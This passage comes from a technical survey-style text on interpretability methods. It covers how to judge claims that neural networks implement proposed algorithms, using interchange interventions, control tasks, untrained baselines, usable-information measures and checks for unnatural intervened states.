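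Sutter and colleagues suggest that the dip may come from a phase in which the model predicts words mostly by their overall frequency. If the output then depends little on context, it also depends little on the hidden state, which makes it harder to change through φ. A map may therefore need to be more complex because the later layers respond weakly to the hidden state, even if the variable is just as easy to read as before.

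A perfect score requires a less complex map after training than before. The curve of accuracy against complexity shows this change, but an experiment with only the eight-layer map would have found no difference between the untrained and trained models. However, training might make many facts about the text easier to read and change, including variables that the model does not use for this task. Crediting the improvement to this algorithm would therefore require curves for rival algorithms too.

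Curves for two algorithms can cross, as they appear to do in the networks trained normally on the distributive-law task. "And-Or" did better with orthogonal maps, and neither algorithm did better with ten-layer RevNets. With one-layer RevNets, "And-Or-And" was nearly perfect at a hidden size of only 4, while "And-Or" did not reach a perfect score in the second layer at any size. These scores are not quite comparable, because the one-layer scores are means over five runs and the others are the best of ten. Still, a researcher who tried only one kind of map could have favoured either algorithm, or neither, depending on the map.

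During training, IIA for "And-Or-And" in the last two layers rose and then fell with simpler maps, while it stayed near 100% with RevNets. Sutter and colleagues tentatively suggest that the network stored the variables in a simple form at first and a nonlinear form later. But the RevNets' high scores are weak evidence that the variables were still there, since nonlinear maps also did well on untrained copies of the networks studied.

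### Reading a curve

The following scores are invented to illustrate three ways of reading a curve. They give the IIA, in percent, for two algorithms, P and Q, on a trained network and an untrained copy:

| Map | P, trained | P, untrained | Q, trained | Q, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 80 | 50 | 55 | 50 |
| 1-layer RevNet | 86 | 55 | 75 | 60 |
| 2-layer RevNet | 90 | 62 | 96 | 85 |
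| 4-layer RevNet | 93 | 80 | 99 | 97 |
| 8-layer RevNet | 96 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

A researcher can set a target accuracy and find the simplest map that reaches it, but the ranking of P and Q then depends on the target. At 95%, Q needs two layers and P needs eight, so Q looks better. At 80%, P needs only a rotation while Q still needs two layers, so P looks better.

The area under the curve does not require choosing a target, but it depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. If the five maps are equally spaced, the average height of the trained curve is 89.3 for P and 86.9 for Q. If the axis shows the number of layers, with the rotation at zero, the step from four layers to eight takes up half the axis. The averages are then 91.5 for P and 92.9 for Q, so the order of P and Q reverses without any change in the scores.

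The gap between the trained and untrained curves estimates how much of the accuracy comes from training the network. For P, the gap is 30 points with a rotation and 31 with one layer. For Q, it is never more than 15. With two layers, Q reaches 96% on the trained network, but the same kind of map reaches 85% on the untrained one. By this measure, the evidence for P is stronger, even though Q scores higher with every map of two or more layers. With eight layers, the gap almost disappears for both, so scores from maps that complex cannot support either algorithm.

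Training failures like those in the Pythia experiments also affect real curves, so each measured score is only a lower bound on the best IIA in its class. One bad run can put a false dip in the curve. Experimenters can reduce this problem by repeating each run and tuning the settings separately for each map size.

### Different measures of complexity

A curve also requires an order from simple to complex, and different measures order the same classifiers or maps differently. Pimentel and colleagues found that the choice could change which representation came out ahead. These are their hypervolumes for part-of-speech tags in Marathi:

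| Measure of complexity | BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Rank | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Memorising shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.57 |

BERT leads when complexity is measured by the norm or by rank, but fastText leads when it is measured by memorisation. The first two rows used linear probes, while the third used networks with up to five layers. Changing the complexity measure often means changing the family of classifiers as well.

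Ranking alignment maps by parameter count can reverse their order by depth. Pythia-410M has 1,024 activations at each token position, so a rotation of its hidden state has 523,776 degrees of freedom. If each learned function in the RevNet has a single hidden layer of 64 neurons, one RevNet layer has 2 × (512 × 64 + 64 × 512) = 131,072 weights, ignoring biases. One layer therefore has about a quarter as many parameters as the rotation, four layers have almost exactly as many, and eight have about twice as many. Plotting the Pythia curve against parameter count would move the rotation from the simple end to the middle.

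Ranking maps by how much they stretch their inputs gives yet another order. A deep RevNet whose learned functions change slowly can have a lower condition number than a linear map that magnifies one direction a thousandfold, even though the linear map cannot combine information from the base and the source as the RevNet can.

Pimentel and colleagues call the measurement of a probe's complexity "a very open problem" and distinguish several things it could mean. A measure can apply to a whole family of models or to one trained member. It can describe which functions the family can represent, or which ones training is likely to find. Sutter and colleagues varied depth and hidden size, which are properties of the family. Because a ten-layer RevNet may learn a nearly linear map, the horizontal axis shows only how complex φ could have been.

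Description length measures both accuracy and complexity in bits, but it still depends on the researcher's choices. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), whose probes use this approach, gives the usual rule of preferring the class of models with the shortest achievable code. Applied to alignment maps, this rule would select a class without an arbitrary target for IIA. But the variational code depends on the distribution α that Alice and Bob choose in advance, and Pimentel and colleagues point out that a researcher can choose it to favour particular probes. In the extreme case, a distribution concentrated on one false φ would allow that map to be encoded in almost no bits. The online code doesn't require such a distribution, but it depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure.

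### Choosing a point on the curve

Even if researchers agree on how to measure the complexity of φ, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't say how much is allowed. The curve therefore has to serve as evidence of how much of the algorithm the network itself carries out, which the definition doesn't cover.

Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the scores from orthogonal maps followed Pythia's accuracy more closely, although they admit they cannot justify this preference formally. However, accuracy measures whether a model solves the task, not how. If Pythia had learned the task through a different algorithm, its accuracy would have risen while its score on a good test of the ABAB-ABBA algorithm stayed low. A map class whose scores always followed accuracy would then wrongly indicate that Pythia used the ABAB-ABBA algorithm.

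φ contributes something even at the linear end of the curve, since orthogonal maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy. Neuroscientists often use linear maps to compare brain activity with computational models, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others think they may be unnecessarily restrictive.

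Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide case by case. Those with reason to expect that a model stores a particular variable linearly may restrict φ to linear maps, and the rest have to examine the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In later work on parasite features, Sutter, Yao and colleagues warn that more expressive maps are more likely to find spurious pathways, but they still recommend harder tasks and more expressive maps when simple methods fail. They found a false match for the carried 1 in Llama, which shows the risk of following that advice without further checks.

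## Comparing against untrained networks and shuffled variables

An IIA of 90% is good evidence that a network implements an algorithm if the same class of maps scores only 50% when the network cannot be implementing it, but worthless if the maps score 90% in that case too. On this view, researchers should judge a score only against this baseline.

Researchers can create such a case by keeping the algorithm and replacing the network with an untrained copy, which shows how much of the score depends on training. They can also keep the trained network and use a control algorithm, in which they assign the variable's values to inputs at random. This shows how easily φ fits a variable that the network's task does not require. Both methods come from work on probes.

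### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later reused, in which every occurrence of a word gets the same random part-of-speech tag. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the difference in accuracy the probe's selectivity:

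selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer were almost equally accurate, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2% and the hidden-layer probe 92.8%, so their selectivity was 26.0 and 4.5 respectively. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

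Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find each word's grammatical parent. The probe with a hidden layer was right 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe that compares hidden states through a single matrix. But the simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6, compared with −0.7 for the probe with a hidden layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the simpler probe cannot reach some of the information about sentence structure, so choosing probes by selectivity alone could miss it.

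*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags make a trivial task unlike real language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the best model for the control task memorises words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the probe alone is responsible for its accuracy on random tags. The paper's own probe reached 74.48% on them, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The control score depends on the network as well as the probe, because any tag attached to a word is easy to learn if the hidden state makes the word's identity easy to read.

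### Building a control algorithm

A control algorithm for interventions must give the right answer when there is no swap. Otherwise, a network that solves the task would fail the test for reasons unrelated to φ. The random variable should therefore affect the answer only after a swap.

The ABAB-ABBA algorithm for indirect objects can serve as a template. After a swap, it keeps the base's correct answer if base and source follow the same pattern, and switches to the other name if they do not. To build the control, we toss a coin for each object that the sentences mention, and let r(x) be the result for the object in sentence x. The algorithm's variable holds r, and its final step compares that variable with the base's own coin toss:

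- if r(s) = r(b), output the correct name for the base
- if r(s) ≠ r(b), output the other name

Without a swap, the two values are equal and the answer is correct. Suppose "mango" came up heads and "book" came up tails. If Kristi gives Juana a mango in the base and the source is about a book, the swap makes the control algorithm output Kristi instead of Juana. There is no reason to expect a language model to choose recipients this way, so a high IIA would show that φ can fit an arbitrary variable.

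The same method works for the carried one in addition. Let v be 1 if the ones digits carry and 0 otherwise. A swap in the real algorithm changes the answer by 10 × (v(s) − v(b)). For the control, we toss a coin for each of the 100 pairs of ones digits to set r to 0 or 1. The change should keep the same form, 10 × (r(s) − r(b)). If we instead reversed the base's carry whenever the tosses differed, the same pair of tosses would have to add 10 for some bases and subtract 10 for others. A linear map with one coordinate would do poorly for the same reason as in the XOR network, even if it could easily read r, and the baseline would be too low.

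The coin tosses should also be assigned to items that recur, such as objects or digits. If every sentence had its own toss, the training data would not help predict the toss for a new sentence, and even a very flexible map would score at chance on the test swaps. The number of training swaps must also match, because a RevNet can memorise a small set of arbitrary answers but not a large one.

Since the control algorithm solves the task, Theorem 1 also applies to it. An unrestricted φ can therefore reach 100% on both the real algorithm and the control, which gives it a selectivity of zero.

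Geiger and colleagues instead compared against plausible rival algorithms, such as "identity of first argument". A low score for a rival is informative, but a high score is ambiguous because the network might actually use the rival's variable. A random variable largely avoids this ambiguity.

### Arbitrary outputs in CausalGym

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) adapted selectivity to interventions. They built 29 tasks from English grammar and tested Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each task uses pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as the gender of the subject, which changes the next word from "he" to "she". Every method they compared swaps the hidden state's value along a single direction.

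They measured the effect of a swap as a log odds-ratio:

effect = log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p′(y_s | b, s) / p′(y_b | b, s) ]

Here y_b and y_s are the correct next words for the base and the source, and p and p′ are the model's probabilities before and after the swap. An effect of zero means the swap did not change the relative odds of the two words.

For the control task, they kept the same sentences but required the swap to produce arbitrary words, with "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". Selectivity is the effect on the real words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones. The results below are averages over tasks and layers, using the best position in each layer:

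| Parameters | Effect, DAS | Effect, linear probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.20 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

DAS had a much larger effect than the probe, but it was less selective in models with 160 million parameters or more. In the largest model, a selectivity of 2.48 implies that the effect on "dog" and "give" averaged at least 7.47 at the positions where DAS worked best on the real words. At least three quarters of the effect therefore did not depend on using the real words. Arora and colleagues attribute much of DAS's advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training.

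This comparison penalizes DAS more than the probe. The probe learns only to separate two classes of sentences, and changing the required words doesn't change those classes. Its direction is therefore the same in both tasks, so it is never fitted to the control task. The control corrects the DAS score for flexibility but provides little information about the probe's flexibility.

The task also differs from a shuffled-variable control. Pythia probably represents gender, and the task tests whether training can connect gender to outputs it does not normally affect. A control based on coin tosses uses ordinary outputs but an arbitrary variable, so a map could fail one control and pass the other.

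### Scores on untrained networks

The original DAS paper already included an untrained baseline. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to random networks on hierarchical equality, keeping the input at 16 numbers and varying the number of hidden neurons. IIA stayed at 50% in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. They had predicted this, because more neurons give DAS more random structure to search, and they took the result as a check that DAS cannot create new behaviour from nothing. But it also shows that even a rotation can find usable structure by chance when there are enough directions to search.

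*Interpretability at Scale* repeated the check on the language model LLaMA-7B with random weights. The task was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an amount lay between two prices. In the first layer, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, while always guessing the more common answer would have scored 66%. Where IIA was near 66%, DAS could make the network answer "yes" or "no", but not choose between them. It could also make the network answer "dog" or "give". The map scored 0% on a second random network, so it depended on the first network's particular weights.

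The same study shows that chance accuracy depends on the algorithm, because algorithms differ in how often a swap changes the required answer. In the trained Alpaca model, an untrained random rotation scored about 50% for an algorithm that checks the lower price and about 60% for one that measures the distance from the middle of the range. The best trained maps reached 90% and 70%, about 40 and 10 points higher. A random rotation shows only what an arbitrary swap achieves, so to find out what training φ can achieve by itself, researchers have to train it on a network that has not learned the task.

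### How the difference shrinks as the map grows

These invented scores, in percent, show how both baselines change with the size of the map:

| Map | Real algorithm, trained network | Real algorithm, untrained network | Control algorithm, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 82 | 51 | 54 |
| Small nonlinear | 93 | 72 | 68 |
| Large nonlinear | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The linear map has the lowest IIA on the trained network, but it scores 31 and 28 points above the baselines. The small nonlinear map scores 21 and 25 points above them. For the large nonlinear map, both differences are zero, so its perfect score provides no evidence for the algorithm.

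Part of the shrinkage occurs because scores can't exceed 100%. The small nonlinear map scores 72% on the untrained network, so it can improve by at most 28 points, and it gains 21 of them, or 75%. The linear map gains 31 of a possible 49, or 63%. The linear map therefore has the larger raw gain, but the small nonlinear map gains a larger share of the available points. There is no theoretical reason to prefer either measure, so a paper should report the scores themselves. The large map already scores 100% on the untrained network, so its share is undefined (0/0).

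### When the baselines mislead

An untrained network still carries information about its input, and the smallest Pythia models matched the indirect object algorithm better before training than after it. If a trained network scores lower than its untrained version, it may therefore be only because training made the input harder to read from the network.

Hewitt and Liang found a case where the two baselines lead to different conclusions. A linear probe tagged parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network that received the same word embeddings, so by this comparison the trained layer added almost nothing. But the probe's selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Word identities were harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied more on something the layer had computed.

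A difference of zero shows that the test is uninformative, not that the variable is absent. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to implement the "And-Or" algorithm, and it did, but their RevNets scored no higher for that algorithm than for the competing one.

The baseline can also be too low because training φ failed, as it would have for one untrained Pythia model if the researchers had stopped training φ early. A baseline that is too low makes the trained network seem to have an advantage that isn't real.

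A false match that depends on the trained weights, such as a parasite feature, can pass both tests. An untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that adds exactly 10 to a sum, so the false carry variable in Llama should beat that baseline. It may also beat a shuffled variable, because a linear map can separate sums that carry from those that don't but may be unable to separate digit pairs labeled by coin toss. Testing with arbitrary outputs does expose this match, since similar maps could also change the sum by any number from 1 to 9.

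### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with untrained networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper argues that interpretability methods have the same problem whenever they find an explanation in a network that has learned nothing.

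The null hypothesis is that the explanation arises from random computation. To test it, a researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and then on B randomised networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p is evidence against the null hypothesis. The smallest possible value is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 randomised networks and 1/101 (about 0.0099) with 100. Suppose the small nonlinear map in the invented table scores 93% on the trained network, and 3 of 20 untrained copies score at least 93%. Then p is 4/21 (about 0.19), even though the average untrained score is only 72%. For the large map, every untrained copy scores 100%, so p is 1.

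The paper's experiments use probes rather than interventions. In one, linear probes used BERT's hidden states to predict whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer did better than random guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomly reinitialised copies of the model. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

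The result also depends on what the researcher randomises. In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The control kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later blocks. The probes explained about 45% of the variation at the embeddings and about 38% after the random blocks, and the final trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. This comparison isolates what the trained blocks add to the embeddings. Randomising every weight would have measured the effect of training as a whole.

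Researchers using DAS often search many layers and positions and report the best IIA. If each of 20 locations had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Researchers should therefore repeat the same search on every randomised network and compare the best scores. The paper points out that several kinds of null model take no more compute than one forward pass, but testing alignment maps takes more because φ has to be trained again for each randomised network. Using 20 randomised networks requires at least 20 more training runs.

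*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing such false findings "a low bar". Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that φ can use something in the trained network that random networks lack, but two incompatible algorithms can both pass the test.

### What to report

A paper that claims a match should report the IIA for the real algorithm on the trained network, for the same algorithm on several untrained copies, and for a control algorithm on the trained network. All three measurements need the same map class, intervention size and number of swaps, and equal effort in tuning φ. The paper should also report the chance level for each algorithm, the number of locations searched, the variation between runs, and which weights were random.

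The control should test the most likely alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when the researchers patch it into another run. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can do using position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish successes from failures there. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Similarly, if an alignment map might be relying on the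 names in a sentence, the control should assign random labels to names rather than objects.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property. For an alignment map, a large difference supports the narrower claim that maps of this class fit the proposed variable more easily than an arbitrary one in this network. If the difference is close to zero, the researcher should report that the map class cannot test the algorithm and try a more restricted class.

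## Counting only what the network's own later layers can read

Comparisons with untrained networks and shuffled variables measure how much φ can achieve by itself, but a false match that depends on the trained weights can score above both baselines. Another approach limits φ by what the network can do, counting a variable as encoded only if the network's own later layers can extract it from the hidden state and use it. A hidden state that identifies the whole input would then no longer count as encoding everything computable from that input.

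### Information that a given reader can use

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, ignores how hard the information is to extract. By this measure, an encrypted message reveals as much as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading:

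H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(y | x) over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

X is the reader's input, Y is what the reader has to predict, and V is the family of prediction functions it may use. H_V(Y) is the reader's uncertainty about Y when it has no input. If V contains every function, I_V is Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with Gaussian noise of fixed size, I_V is the variance that linear regression explains.

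Suppose a layer holds two random bits, a and b, as 1 or −1 in two neurons. The layer contains one bit of Shannon information about a XOR b. A linear reader, which passes a weighted sum of the neurons through a logistic function, gets zero bits because it can do no better than giving each answer a probability of 50% every time. A reader with a small hidden layer gets the whole bit. If the next layer writes a XOR b into a single neuron, a linear reader of that layer gets the bit too.

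Computation has therefore created usable information, although it can never create Shannon information. In an injective network, every layer contains the same Shannon information about the input, but usable information can still rise and fall from layer to layer, so it can show what the network has computed so far.

V-information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from N examples. The bound grows with the complexity of V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

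### A reader built like the next component

The definition works for any V, so a researcher still has to choose one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that this choice should be based on the network's architecture. To measure how much information a component could extract, they propose training a probe with exactly the same form as that component, because a weaker probe would underestimate the amount and a stronger one would overestimate it.

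They applied the principle to syntax in BERT and two related models. Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that see several words at once, so the models can use relations between words only through them. A head compares words i and j by computing

α(i, j) = (K r(i)) · (Q r(j))

where r(i) is the hidden state of word i, and K and Q are learned matrices. It then turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The probe has the same form and size, but its K and Q start at random values and learn to predict the sentence's syntax tree, which links each word to its grammatical parent. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of such products over all possible trees.

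Using a deep neural network as the reader, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attention-shaped probe extracted most of it:

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

The results for BERT in Basque, Tamil and Turkish were similar. The probe could not extract most of the information from an untrained network with BERT's architecture, so training had evidently made syntax readable. An earlier style of probe, which amounts to setting K equal to Q, recovered at most 23 bits in English. That probe was weaker than the component it represented and made the models look less capable than they are.

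The experiment shows what a head could extract, which is only an upper limit on what BERT's heads do extract. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights of BERT's own heads into the tree formula, no head produced anything close to a syntax tree. Each head might use part of the tree, but the experiment does not establish whether BERT's attention uses syntax at all.

The inert gender neuron from the parasite feature thought experiment is an extreme case. A probe with the same architecture as the next layer could read it easily because the probe learns its own weights, but the real layer cannot because the neuron has no outgoing connections.

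In the equality network, only the output step follows the third layer. It computes a weighted sum for each answer, so under this principle a reader of the third layer should be linear. That layer should then be judged by the low scores of orthogonal maps rather than the near-perfect scores of ten-layer RevNets. Earlier in the network, or before an MLP in a transformer, the next component applies a nonlinear function, so the principle would allow some nonlinear readers there.

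### What interchange interventions leave untested

IIA already meets part of this standard because, after a swap, the network's later layers run on h′ with their trained weights. A high score therefore shows that those layers respond to h′. In this respect IIA is stricter than probing, which trains a new model to read the representation.

But φ has already extracted the variable from the source's hidden state, and φ⁻¹ has determined the state that the later layers receive. In the two-neuron XOR network, those layers never read v.

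Sutter, Yao and colleagues use the term "V-abstraction" for causal abstraction with alignment maps from a family V. Xu and colleagues also use the letter V, but for a family of readers. A reader only predicts the variable, whereas an alignment map also writes a new hidden state.

Pimentel and colleagues did not apply their principle to interventions. Extending it to cover both reading and writing leads to three requirements:

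- A function of the same form as the next component can recover the variable from the hidden state.
- The states that swaps create resemble natural states, so that the later layers process them in their usual way.
- The network does worse on the task when a researcher removes the variable from the hidden state.

### Swapped states that no input produces

Interventions often violate the second requirement. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant, Han and colleagues, gives a geometric reason. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. A swap that takes the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. The only convex regions that swaps never leave are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because the range of each coordinate there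 doesn't depend on the others.

Grant and colleagues then measured the effect in language models based on Llama. They tested DAS, sparse autoencoders (which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned features) and mean-difference patching (which adds the average difference between two classes to a state). They compared natural and altered states using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, this distance was larger than it was between two sets of natural states.

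Many such departures are harmless. If the next weight matrix maps the change to zero, the later layers receive the same numbers. If those layers use only the sign of a coordinate, an unusual value with the right sign has no effect either.

A departure is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a small network that outputs "A" when the sum of three units is positive, and the third unit is zero on every natural input. When they added the average difference between the classes to two states of class B, the output changed to A for both. For one of them, only the third unit was active, so the intervention produced the right answer through a mechanism the network does not normally use.

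The other state reached A through the first unit, which natural A states also use. Grant and colleagues suggest moving altered states back into the region spanned by natural A states, which cancels the effect of the third unit. In this example, it also stops the other state from reaching A. Both states move to the midpoint of the two natural A states, which the network does not classify as A, so a state between natural states is not always natural itself.

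An altered state can also seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. In an extended version of the network, the same altered state gives A when a context value is below 0.75 and a third answer, C, when the value is above 0.75. Natural states never give C when that value is below 1. An experiment that only used values below 0.75 would miss the problem, and nobody can test every context.

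### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is an additional training loss. For each swap, they find natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables have the values they should have after the swap, and average the hidden states of those inputs. The loss penalises h′ for its distance from this average and for pointing in a different direction:

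loss = ½‖h′ − h(target)‖² − ½ cos(h′, h(target))

Adding a small amount of this loss to DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model moved the swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small network with ten classes, ordinary DAS training gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 and an IIA of 99.7%. Training with only a modified version of the loss, applied just to the blocks that hold the variables, gave 0.007 and 99.9%.

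In another test, they divided the classes into two groups, trained a map on one group and tested it on the other. Maps trained with the new loss did better. Over 30 runs, the distance measured during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the other group, and larger distances went with lower scores. This is useful evidence that unnatural states are a practical problem, though only from synthetic data.

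The target exists only if some input gives the variables the required combination of values. Such an input usually exists for the ABAB-ABBA algorithm, because one can write the base sentence with the same two names in the other order. A control algorithm based on coin tosses has no such input, because the toss for "mango" is fixed, so no sentence about a mango has the opposite value. Requiring a natural target would therefore exclude many arbitrary algorithms. It would also exclude some legitimate tests, since researchers sometimes want to separate two variables that always occur together.

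### False matches among nearly natural states

Keeping swapped states close to natural ones does not stop φ from computing the algorithm itself. In the XOR example, the lookup table sent one swap to the state (1, 31), far from the natural state (1, 1), but the network gives the same answer from (1, 1.0031). Adjusting the other entries in the same way puts every swapped state within about 0.005 of a natural one and keeps IIA at 16/16. The smooth map for the same network, which twists the plane, produces an exactly natural state on every swap.

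In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) found a similar problem in language models. They added artificial hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. In the simplest design, each pathway is a unit whose threshold is higher than any value the test prompts produce, so it stays at zero unless an intervention activates it. Switching the pathways off then shows which interventions had depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on tasks that required choosing between "is" and "are" or between "he" and "she".

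Liu and Chen tested whether a swapped state's distance from the nearest natural state could identify successes that depended on a planted pathway. They scored each measure by how often it ranked such a success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing would score 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. It never scored above 0.62 on either task. They suggest that the planted pathways let small changes alter the answer, while genuine successes often need larger ones.

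Liu and Chen got better results from a test further downstream. They reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range, a case that suits it by design. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activation helped in most of these cases, but on Qwen's pronoun task no measure was reliably better than chance.

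DAS also tended to use the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when an easily detected pathway was present during training, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through it. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers, which cut this share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. They did not try the penalty on the larger models.

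In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range. This is reassuring only about pathways that depend on out-of-range neurons, since the same check caught at most 2.6% of false successes when the neurons stayed within range.

### Use as a condition of representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long distinguished a state that carries information from one that a system uses. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies this distinction to neural networks. It divides a network into an upstream part, which produces a pattern of activations, and a downstream part, which turns that pattern into an output. The pattern represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the pattern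 can misrepresent the property.

Harding applies an intervention called "ablate" to test whether a network uses a piece of information. The intervention must remove the information in the form that the downstream part of the network decodes, and leave the activations otherwise unchanged. If the network then performs the task as well as before, it was not using the information.

A removal test has to work without the φ being tested. Suppose we test the smooth XOR map by setting to zero the coordinate of φ(h) that is supposed to hold a. This gives (0, 0) and (1, 0) the same state, although they need different answers, so accuracy falls to 50% and the network seems to depend on a. If we instead set the second neuron to zero, which removes everything a linear reader can recover about a, accuracy stays at 100%. The loss in the first case came from φ⁻¹, which mapped the altered code back into the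 state space.

Harding includes misrepresentation among her conditions because representations should help explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Her example is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to the other two but rejects this one, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything.

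Errors could still be useful evidence about an alignment map. If a network sometimes gets x1 = x2 wrong, a genuine block for that variable should hold the wrong value on some of those inputs. The lookup table in the proof of Theorem 1 identifies the input and computes the variable from it, so its block never holds a wrong value, even in a network that gets every answer wrong. One could also build an unrestricted φ that errs on chosen inputs, but the test would be fair if the researcher fixed φ before looking at the errors.

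### Three cases

In the XOR network, a linear reader can recover the variable a, and the swapped states can be natural or almost natural. Only removing a reveals the false match, because the network performs perfectly without it.

An untrained network also fails this test, because it performs the task at chance and removing a variable cannot make its performance worse. The untrained Pythia models therefore fail despite their perfect IIA. Readability alone would be a less reliable criterion, because a wide random layer may make many variables easy to read.

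The magnitude-coded recurrent networks are the hardest case. They certainly use all nine tokens, because they repeat them in order. But a single step of the network can identify only the current token, and reaching the ninth takes eight rounds of subtraction. A reader limited to one step's computation would therefore detect only one token in the hidden state. The reader should instead be the same recurrent unit run nine times, with each output token fed back as the next input.

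Swaps cause no difficulty here, because replacing one token gives the natural state for another sequence. Removal is less straightforward, because removing a contribution that the network clearly depends on can mostly damage a different variable. In the one-number version of the code, removing the second token's contribution from (a, b, b) gives 0.84. The decoder reads the first token as a, subtracts 1 to get −0.16, and correctly reads the second as b. It then adds back 0.4 to get 0.24 and wrongly reads the third token as a. Across all sequences, the decoder gets the second token wrong half the time and the third token wrong every time.

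### How many layers the reader should have

The recurrent networks illustrate the general objection that several layers together can read what one layer cannot. In a transformer, the residual stream carries a variable past the next component, so later components can read it directly too.

Allowing the reader to include all the remaining layers makes it too powerful. The equality network learned to compare x1 with x2, so a reader with its full architecture can learn to do the same from the raw input. The input would then count as encoding x1 = x2 before the network had computed anything. A reader can show where the network computes a variable only if it is too weak to compute that variable itself. A researcher can report how usable information changes as the reader grows from one component to several, but this brings back the problem of choosing a point on a curve.

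### Information that a network carries but does not need

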